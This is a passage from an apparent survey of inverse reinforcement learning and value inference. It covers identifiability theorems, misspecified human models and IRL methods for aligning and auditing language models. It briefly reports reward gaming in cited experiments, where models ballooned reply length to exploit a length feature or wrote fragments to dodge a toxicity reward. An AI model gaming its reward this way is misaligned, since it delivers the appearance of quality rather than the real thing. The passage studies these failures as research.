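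This would help with the dieter if she gradually stopped eating cake. But habits and addictions also grow stronger with repetition. A smoker who goes from one cigarette a day to twenty may have discovered that she likes smoking, or she may have become less able to stop. The assumption allows only the first explanation.

Later researchers, such as Skalse and Abate in their theorems on non-exponential discounting, accept that some assumption is necessary. They fix a type of planner and ask how much ambiguity about the reward remains.

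### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem concerns what an observer can learn from a policy, and two people with the same policy may have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has three kings and two tens. She will beat Bob unless he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If she calls, two exactly opposite rewards could explain it. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win.

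Someone who could read her reasoning would know which reward she has. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls because it is below one half, she wants him to win. Both procedures lead to the same action here, so the action alone does not distinguish them.

Internal variables are much harder to read in a brain than in a program that gives them helpful names. An observer would have to establish that a pattern of activity stands for "my chance of winning". Armstrong also gives an example in which even knowing the full program doesn't settle what the agent values. A simple agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. With the same program, the switch might stand for surgery that forces the agent to act against its wishes,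 release from a tiresome social obligation, or a change in which button it enjoys.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong discusses his later proposal to look for components of preferences inside the brain and combine them in a way that respects what people want their preferences to be. He starts with the brain because the theorem rules out defining preferences from behaviour alone. The proposal still needs normative assumptions about which brain states count as components and how to combine them.

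Another reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* objects to assigning people reward functions at all. A pen writes until someone presses the button that retracts its tip, but nobody infers a reward function from this behaviour. If people don't have reward functions either, the theorem shows only that a poor description of people has no unique best version. This may be true, but it doesn't help a designer whose machine is meant to maximise whatever reward it infers. Christiano similarly suspects that progress in cognitive science would show the question to be badly defined, and asks what designers should do then.

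### How much a helper needs to know

In his essay, Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real observers have far less data and computing power, and he considers it wide open.

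He says the problem is hard because accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help solve it. A perfectly accurate model of the dieter lets a machine imitate her, so it serves salad and then cake. To do better than she does, the machine must leave out her mistakes, and only a model of those mistakes can identify them. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair" and doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

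Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues take this approach in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They assume that a person plans a little, acts and then plans again, and they infer her goal even from actions that fail. The inferred explanation only has to be good enough for the task, even if others also fit. Christiano does not expect this to be sufficient for designing a city or running a company.

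Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as inferring a utility function (a score for whole histories of the world) that captures what people care about, and then having an AI system maximise it. Shah first considers whether this is possible in principle, with unlimited computing power and data. The data could include how a person would behave in a simulated world with false memories of her life. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as a system acting before it has finished learning, but the system still needs a model of people's mistakes.

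One of his readers suggests learning in two stages. The system would first find out how people want to live while they work out their values, and give them a safe and supportive environment for doing so. It would then learn the full utility function only from the lives they lead there. Shah replies that this too contains a model of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He considers it better than most such models. The reader answers that people are almost certainly wrong about how they want their lives to go as well.

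Shah doubted from the start of his essay series, *Value Learning*, that ambitious value learning was the right aim, and the series later questions whether an AI system needs a utility function at all. By 2019, when he and his colleagues published their experiments on learning biases, he was no longer very optimistic about it. He expected the impossibility result to cause problems in theory but not in practice, and thought a system was unlikely to need to infer all human values perfectly. He preferred systems that begin with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning while they act on it.

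For the dieter, such a system might start with a few rough assumptions, for example that people mean most of what they say and dislike it when others hide their food. It could ask whether she would like the cake out of sight, and put it back if she complained. It would still have to interpret her complaint, because "give me the cake" at nine in the evening may express what she values or be the lapse she wanted help with. If the system always followed her latest instruction, it would not need a theory of her mind to decide, and she could correct most of its errors easily. But it would also give her the cake every evening, so she would do no better than on her own at the one thing she finds difficult.

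## How wrong a model of the human can be before the inferred reward fails

Any behavioural model a learner assumes will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether a small error in the behavioural model makes the inferred reward slightly wrong or completely wrong.

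A model of the human can predict behavior well and still lead to the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal but gets some detail of her plan wrong might predict only 98. If someone offered her the goal on day 1 without the work, she would accept, but a helper that chose the first model for its accuracy would decline on her behalf.

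Steinhardt and Evans's other main example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work itself has a reward of −1, and finishing it adds a reward R that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. They ran Bayesian IRL on her choices with two models. The first treated her as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she finally wrote it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because only noise could account for the whole sequence under this model. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a high probability that R was below 1.

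The history of language modelling made Steinhardt and Evans doubt that the right explanation would eventually give the best predictions. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but the models that best predicted the next word treated text as little more than a sequence. Long-term goals are also hard to infer from the available data. An internet company may record a student reading course notes every day, but not the exam she is reading them for.

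### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the problem a precise form. The learner's behavioural model is a function f from rewards to policies, and the person's real behaviour follows some other function g. The learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is her true reward, and settles on a reward R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

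f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to this misspecification if every R_h that solves the equation is close enough to R*. The definition also requires that the learner never see behaviour that f makes impossible, and that f lead to a close enough reward when f is correct. The second condition can fail because of reward ambiguity, also called partial identifiability.

Two rewards can count as close enough if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The paper proves that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes, and multiplying by a positive number. It then works out which errors each standard model tolerates.

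| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and even a correct model leaves the ranking uncertain |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong reliability β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight α on randomness, and nothing else |

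In the five-room corridor, a learner that wrongly assumes noisy rationality can still find the best policy. Suppose the walker wants the last room but goes right only 60% of the time, whichever room she is in. A noisily rational walker would turn left less often where doing so loses her more. With β = 1, the learner infers that a left turn loses her 0.41 in every room. The real loss is 0.73 in room 1 and 1.9 in room 4, so the learner ranks some policies wrongly, but it still infers that going right is always best.

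Systematic biases tend to violate the condition in the table. The dieter who usually gives in to cake in the evening takes a worse action more often than her best one, so this guarantee doesn't cover her.

The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises her reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of her own choices. The action she takes most often may therefore earn less reward than another, because it leads to more options. With α = 1, a choice among ten equally good paths is worth ln 10, or about 2.3, more than any one of those paths alone.

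None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The same holds for nearly every natural model, because the result requires only that potential shaping (for the discount factor) or redistribution (for the transitions) leaves behaviour unchanged. But the 2022 analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so even a trivial difference counts as a failure. It suggests that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies.

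### A one per cent error in the discount factor

To check this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a distance:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The reward s(R) is the smallest reward that differs from R only by potential shaping and redistribution, scaled to length one. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward under which all policies are equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between them.

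A model is ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Noisy rationality is ε-robust when the person behaves exactly like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of theirs. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee is possible for any ε below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, or if the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities. A learner that ignored the data and returned a reward of zero everywhere would be within 0.5 of the true reward, so in these cases observing the person doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

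An example with three states (evening, morning and done) shows how this happens. A baker decides in the evening whether to make dough. The effort gives her a reward of −0.8, and fresh bread in the morning gives her 2. If she doesn't make dough, she gets 0. With her discount factor of 0.90, making dough is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. A learner that knows β can recover this value from how often she makes dough, but it can't recover the two rewards separately. If it also knows her discount factor, the ambiguity is harmless here, because every pair of rewards that fits her behavior makes dough worth 1. The ambiguity can cause errors if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead.

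| Effort | Bread | Value of making dough at 0.91 | Value at her real 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (true) | 2 (true) | 1.02 | 1 |
| −0.82 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| −90 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The last three rewards fit her behaviour equally well under the learner's assumption. Under the final one, a person with her discount factor would rather not make dough, so its distance from the true reward is 1. The same can happen with a smaller error in the discount factor, but it requires larger numbers, such as −1,801 and 2,000 for a learner that assumes 0.901.

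A helper that also plans with 0.91 would still make the dough because its two errors cancel, but they may not cancel when the situation changes. Suppose a new recipe takes an extra day. Under the true reward, making dough is still worth 0.82 to the baker, but a helper that uses −181 and 200 calculates a value of about −15 and refuses. Knowing the right discount factor wouldn't prevent this, since −179 and 200 fit at 0.90 and fail in the same way. Within this framework, changing the starting state is the only change of environment that is always safe.

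Wrong transition probabilities cause similar problems. A bet that pays 100 for heads and loses 102 for tails has an expected value of about 1 if heads comes up 51% of the time, but −1 if the coin is fair.

These errors are easy to make because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and IRL researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate show that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy.

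### Small differences in behaviour

The error may also lie in the policy itself, because people deviate slightly from the model or because the learner has seen only a sample of their actions. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to small changes in the policy exactly when it sends distant rewards to distant policies:

if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then f(R₁) and f(R₂) differ by more than δ.

If the possible rewards include all rewards of some fixed size, no continuous behavioural model, including noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, satisfies this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ.

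For example, if someone with β = 1 values coffee 0.01 more than tea, she chooses coffee 50.25% of the time, and if she valued tea 0.01 more, she would choose coffee 49.75% of the time. The two policies differ by only half a percentage point, but the distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. The learner would need to see about 160,000 choices before the share of coffee was likely to be two standard errors from one half.

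But a wrong answer lowers her reward by only 0.01 per drink. The distance measure doesn't reflect this because it scales every reward function to the same length. The theorem therefore shows only that small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, not that they lead to large regret. The baker's case is more serious, because a helper that adopts the last reward function in the table and plans with her real discount factor lowers her reward by 1 every evening.

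### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the difference between the person's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π*/π̃) over the person's actions, which is zero if the policies agree.

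Their negative theorem concerns continuous actions, such as setting a heating dial. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model's in every state, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. Suppose she likes a cool room but is oddly drawn to a very narrow range of settings around the dial's maximum. If the only observation is a setting in that range, the learner infers that she likes heat. Her policy is still close to the model's because the range is so narrow that she would rarely choose a setting in it.

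Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset, and those actions are unrepresentative of what she normally does. They exclude such cases by requiring strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Under this assumption,

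E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ* are the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits.

Suppose the learner has unlimited data. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃ over the person's actions when the assumed model has parameters θ. The learner picks the parameters θ̃ that minimize L.

1. The curvature of the assumed model means that L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
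2. No model can make this average lower than the person's real policy does, and at θ* the assumed model exceeds that minimum by exactly the KL divergence. L(θ*) therefore exceeds L(θ̃) by at most the KL divergence.

Putting the two together gives the bound.

Suppose a person's reward for coffee is 1 higher than for tea, but a habit makes her choose as if the difference were 1.5. She chooses coffee 82% of the time, while the model predicts 73%, and the KL divergence is 0.021. The learner infers a difference of 1.5, so the squared error is 0.25. If the difference must lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound on the squared error is 0.39. If the difference can be as large as 7, c falls to 0.0009 and the bound rises to 45. This is because a person with such a strong preference almost never chooses the other option, which makes it hard to infer the strength of the preference from her choices.

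The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error in the reward may require cutting the divergence to a quarter. Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, it is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For the baker this gives 8.9, although the real divergence is about 0.00004. The formula shows that the divergence disappears as the discount factors converge, but it is far too loose to certify a particular inference.

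The log-concavity assumption can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As the parameter increases, the probability of going up falls and then rises again, which a log-concave function cannot do.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the inferred reward grows smoothly with the error in the model of the human. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, while 30% of her moves went in an unintended direction. She either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. The learner assumed she was noisily rational and had to infer the value of the goal. In every gridworld, small model errors went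 with small reward errors.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from the actions of simulated players who either misjudged their thrusters or were still learning the game.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which could make them look as if they were aiming for a closer pad. Hong and colleagues then mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one to get increasingly accurate models of the players. As the models improved, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, and no small error in the model caused a large error in that position.

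These results are encouraging but limited, because every experiment had only one unknown number and the improving models moved straight towards the imitation policy. A psychologist who refines a model may instead correct one bias and introduce another.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the number of unknowns. If the learner is given the value of the baker's effort, −0.8, it only has to solve −0.8 + 0.91b = 1. It infers that bread is worth 1.98 instead of 2, so an error of about 1% in the discount factor causes an error of about 1% in the reward. When the learner has to infer both values, the same mistake can reverse the baker's inferred preference.

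The linear bound doesn't apply to the second case. Changing the two rewards together, so that the value of making dough stays at 1, doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and so is c. Hong and colleagues also explicitly assume that only one set of parameters fits best, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate this assumption.

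The analyses also allow different deviations. For small changes in the policy, Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward and every nearby policy, so it fails if even one combination violates it. Hong and colleagues' bound applies only to the person's actual reward and the states she visits. It allows deviations of any size but weakens as they grow.

They measure error differently too. The two coffee drinkers with preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 have nearly identical parameters but opposite rankings. Doubling a reward changes the parameters a lot but not the ranking. Hong and colleagues considered measuring performance in a new environment instead, but found that they could not bound the error without knowing the environment, because some environments magnify any small disagreement between two rewards. They acknowledge that better measures of similarity exist.

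Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results. For example, if only a single transition has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. A guarantee could also cover only a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. It would then hold with the probability that the true reward is in that set, but it is difficult to know whether human values are in the set.

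Experiments could show which analysis better describes people. An analyst could infer rewards from the same recordings using discount factors from 0.85 to 0.95 and check whether the ranking of policies changes. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, although a stable ranking might still be wrong. In tasks with assigned rewards, researchers could measure whether people's most frequent action in each situation is the best one, as noisy rationality requires. They could also infer a reward in one environment and use it to predict choices in another with different delays or risks. The Lunar Lander study had assigned rewards, but it didn't test transfer to new physics or a reward with several unknown parts.

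### Options the person didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

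Freedman and colleagues call the options a person chooses from her choice set, and under noisy rationality the robot's inference depends on every option in it. If she chooses something outside the set the robot assumed, the error is obvious, and they recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. The problem is harder when the assumed set includes her choice but is otherwise wrong.

Such an error can make the robot infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a traveller dislikes spending money, with a reward of −1 per pound spent, and the only sandwiches she can find cost £10 and £12. She buys the £10 one. The robot considers two possible rewards, −1 and +1 per pound, with β = 1.

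| Prices the robot thinks she saw | What her choice suggests |
|---|---|
| £10, £12 (correct) | She dislikes spending, by 7 to 1 |
| £4, £6, £10 | She likes spending, by 450 to 1 |
| £4, £6, £10, £12 | She likes spending, by 55 to 1 |

In the second row, she appears to have picked the worst option, so the more rational the robot assumes she is, the more confident it becomes in the wrong answer. Adding the £12 sandwich weakens the false conclusion because it gives the robot one option she did reject for its price.

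Freedman and colleagues simulated these errors in four gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best route in her choice set, and the robot inferred her reward from that route. The table gives the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew her true choice set, so negative regret means the robot did better with the wrong choice set than with the right one.

| Was the best route available to her? | Robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
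|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Missing some of her options and adding others | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Missing some of her options and adding others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. A few very bad cases partly account for the average in the last row, and the worst had a regret of 24.7. The last row is also the only situation in which her choice can be the worst on the robot's list, as with the sandwiches at £4, £6 and £10.

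The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, provided she would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that designers assume a long list of options when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a long list can still do harm, as it did in a fifth gridworld. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot treated her as having rejected that route, and its inference led to a regret of 0.67.

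## Rewards inferred from the outputs of language models and their human examples

A written example leaves the rejected alternatives almost entirely unknown, because nobody can list all the replies a person might have written to a question, whereas a robot can at least try to list the sandwiches a traveller might have seen. Researchers have still used IRL on text, both to learn a training reward from good examples and to work out which reward produced a finished language model.

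### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, treat this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In their example, the action "is" turns "The color of the sky" into "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The language model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

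In text generation, the transitions are deterministic and known, so a learner can explore by generating text. But the reward is missing, because there is no score for whether a reply was helpful.

Written examples cover very little of what a person could say. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. A dataset often has one reply per prompt, so it shows only one choice of token in each state the reply passes through. It doesn't show whether the writer rejected another opening as rude or never thought of it.

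A model that copies the examples can easily reach states they don't cover. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a known result that if a behavioural clone errs with probability ε in states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the model can instead learn the expert's choices in the states it reaches itself, the number grows only as Tε. For a reply of 200 tokens and ε = 0.001, the worst case is about 40 expected mistakes with cloning and 0.2 with the second method.

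Many methods simplify the problem by treating a whole reply as one action. This removes the planning, so there is no discount factor to get wrong. But the number of possible replies is astronomical, and the reward has to generalise to nearly all of them from features of the text.

### Telling good writing from a familiar author

Developers often learn rewards from people's comparisons between replies, because picking the better of two replies is easier than writing a good one. But many good examples already exist, such as conversations between customers and experienced support staff. Developers normally use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each token of an example from the text before it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning.

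Fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrator might write. A small model may therefore spread its probability over many kinds of reply, including some it writes badly. Penalising the model instead for replies the demonstrator would be unlikely to write would let it concentrate on fewer kinds. But this requires knowing how likely the demonstrator was to write a given reply, which nobody can calculate for a person.

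A classifier can estimate what is needed. Suppose it sees equal numbers of replies from the demonstrator and the model, and outputs D, the probability that a reply came from the demonstrator. For the best possible classifier,

log D − log(1 − D) = log(demonstrator's probability of the reply / model's probability of the reply).

This quantity can serve as a reward. For example, a reply that the demonstrator is nine times as likely to write as the language model is gets D = 0.9 and a reward of 2.20.

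The classifier may learn who wrote a reply instead of how good it is. If the demonstrator uses semicolons and the model doesn't, a semicolon is strong evidence of authorship but no evidence of quality. Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tune the model on the examples first, then train the classifier to distinguish the model's replies before fine-tuning from its replies after. Both sets come from the same model, so they share many stylistic features. This only partly solves the problem, because fine-tuning can also teach the model to use semicolons.

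They tested this on two sets of prompts, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. Its content filter left only 25,600 replies to 42,500 harmlessness prompts, so demonstrations were probably missing for many of the worst requests.

The fine-tuned model then wrote several replies to each new prompt, and the learned reward selected one. With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected replies beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary replies 68% to 18% on harmlessness and 93% to 3% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. They beat replies selected by a reward model trained on preference comparisons 42% to 23% on harmlessness, but lost to them 32% to 38% on helpfulness. GPT-4 may favour replies that resemble its own, but separate public reward models rated this method's selections at least as highly as those of the model trained on comparisons.

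### A reward made from eight numbers

Another way to keep a classifier from relying on semicolons is to hide them from it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduce PARED, which works as follows:

1. Reduce each reply to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and the length.
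2. Train a classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to separate expert replies from the model's own.
3. Use log D as the reward and train the model to maximise it, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
4. Refit the classifier on the model's latest replies and repeat.

The classifier has 44 weights, which a developer can inspect. GPT-5.1, rather than the human experts suggested by the paper's title, wrote the 4,000 example replies, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier.

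The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's, excluding ties. "Scores only" is a control that rewards the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to favour the expert reply over another reply, without a separate reward. For both models, these other replies came from Qwen.

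| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Scores only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then scores only | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both fine-tuned models, so the examples contained useful information that fine-tuning had not extracted. On Qwen, fine-tuning followed by PARED gave the best result. On Gemma, maximising an equal average of the two scores worked much better than using the weights learned from GPT-5.1's examples. Most of PARED's gain on Gemma came from replies to children.

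PARED seems to help more when fine-tuning achieves less. With 500 examples, fine-tuned Qwen won 57.9% of comparisons, and PARED raised this to 65.5%. On a different set of prompts, with 4,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED without fine-tuning reached 71.7%, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

Wiliński and colleagues also used the reward to select the best of 16 replies from a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier ranked an expert reply above one of the model's 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the selected replies beat randomly chosen ones only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children. The 16 candidates were often similar, which limited how much selection could help.

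A further control suggests that the classifier still partly distinguished between authors, because the eight numbers carried some of their style. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of replies, one with the expert instructions and one without, the classifier ranked the expert reply higher only 68% of the time, compared with 88% when the other replies came from GPT-OSS-20B.

### What the features decide in advance

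The first classifier had positive weights on length, so a longer reply could earn a higher reward. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting it, the average reply from fine-tuned Qwen grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert replies averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the fine-tuned model's replies as more expert-like than the experts' in over 90% of comparisons, but the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's replies to the original model's only 58.1% of the time. Refitting kept the average reply length at about 648 tokens.

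Removing length from the features also solved the problem. Without it, the fine-tuned model won about 84% of comparisons whether or not the classifier was refitted. For the original Qwen, dropping length appears to have raised PARED's result from 72.1% to 84.6%. The two figures come from separate rounds of judging, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of 12 points is large for a choice of features that was not learned from the demonstrations.

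The choice of features also determines much of the reward in advance. The helpfulness score comes from another language model, whose instructions already partly define a good reply. Two replies with the same eight feature values get the same reward, even if one is true and the other is false but plausible. If the experts carefully admit what they don't know, PARED can reward this only to the extent that it changes one of those values.

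Wiliński and colleagues describe two related methods from 2026. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning compares texts by a language model's internal activations, which are far more detailed but have no names for a developer to inspect. VARL combines a classifier with rewards that a program can verify. Its classifiers used length as a shortcut when given whole stories, and training was more stable with summaries.

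PARED's reward also depends on the model it is training, so it describes the expert's values poorly. Suppose an expert is polite in 90% of replies and the model in 50%. If politeness is the only feature, the best classifier gives polite replies a D of 0.64 and rude ones 0.17. Once the model is polite 90% of the time, both get 0.5 and the reward for politeness disappears. If the model becomes polite 99% of the time, rude replies get 0.91 and polite ones 0.48. The reward therefore pushes the model to match the expert's habits, including rudeness in 10% of replies, which may have been a mistake.

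However, closer imitation doesn't fully explain the results. After fine-tuning, further training with PARED increased the combined distance between Qwen's eight features and the experts' from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the judge's ratings improved. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their single judge may favour certain styles or longer replies.

### Auditing a model whose reward is known

When researchers infer a person's reward, they have no known reward to compare it with. With a language model, they can choose a reward, train the model on it, and check whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers it. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Auditor* with seven models of between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

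A toxicity classifier served as the true reward, so less toxic text received a higher reward. Each model was trained to write continuations of about 20 tokens for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. Before training, 12% to 26% of the continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic, depending on the model. Training reduced this to 2% or less for most models.

The audit has three stages. In the first, the auditor takes one continuation from the trained model, o⁺, and one from the original, o⁻, for each prompt. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(o), where φ(o) averages the model's internal representation of the text. The probability that the trained model's text is the preferred one is

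P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model that T-REX uses, with a reliability parameter α. A Gaussian prior on the weights gives an approximate posterior, as in Bayesian IRL.

In the second stage, the auditor processes the pairs in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and measures how much the posterior narrows. It also uses the posterior to flag texts for which the reward is uncertain. The third stage trains the original model on the average inferred reward and compares the result with that of training on the true reward.

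For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's text in 75% of new pairs. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 77%, and its reward separated toxic from non-toxic texts much better. On a second task, where a helpfulness model supplied the true reward, both sizes reached about 73%.

Retraining revealed a failure that these accuracies might have hidden. When retrained with the reward from the first round, Llama-3.2-1B avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as it did with the true reward.

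Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrowing posterior. They compared the five rounds with a single fit:

| Llama-3.2-1B | Single fit | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Size of the posterior (log-determinant) | −196 | −897 |

The posterior became much narrower, but accuracy on pairs didn't improve. With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the posterior, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation. A narrow posterior can be wrong, as it was for the person who goes left against her own preference.

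The uncertainty estimates found unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's AUC was below 0.6. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the formula, because the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, which grows as a text moves away from the average. An auditor can use the estimate to spot unfamiliar text, but not to detect a confident error on familiar text.

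### Concentrating on the pairs that don't fit

If the original model's text is full of insults and the trained model's isn't, almost any plausible reward ranks them correctly, so the pair does little to distinguish between candidate rewards. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pairs that a candidate reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which it calls failures.

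The reward is the sum of two parts. One learns from all pairs, while the other learns only from failures and must meet a stricter requirement, such as a larger gap between the two scores. The algorithm starts with the clearest failures and gradually moves on to subtler ones, while reducing their weight. It can find failures from the score gaps alone or use toxicity labels to identify texts the reward has misjudged.

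Patel and colleagues trained four models with 135 to 410 million parameters to be less toxic and collected 20,000 pairs for each. The table compares versions of maximum entropy IRL on pairs from Pythia-410M. F1 combines precision and recall in classifying toxic text. The last column gives the distance between the inferred and true scores after centring and rescaling both. This distance ranges from 0 for identical scores to 2 for opposite ones.

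| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from score gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

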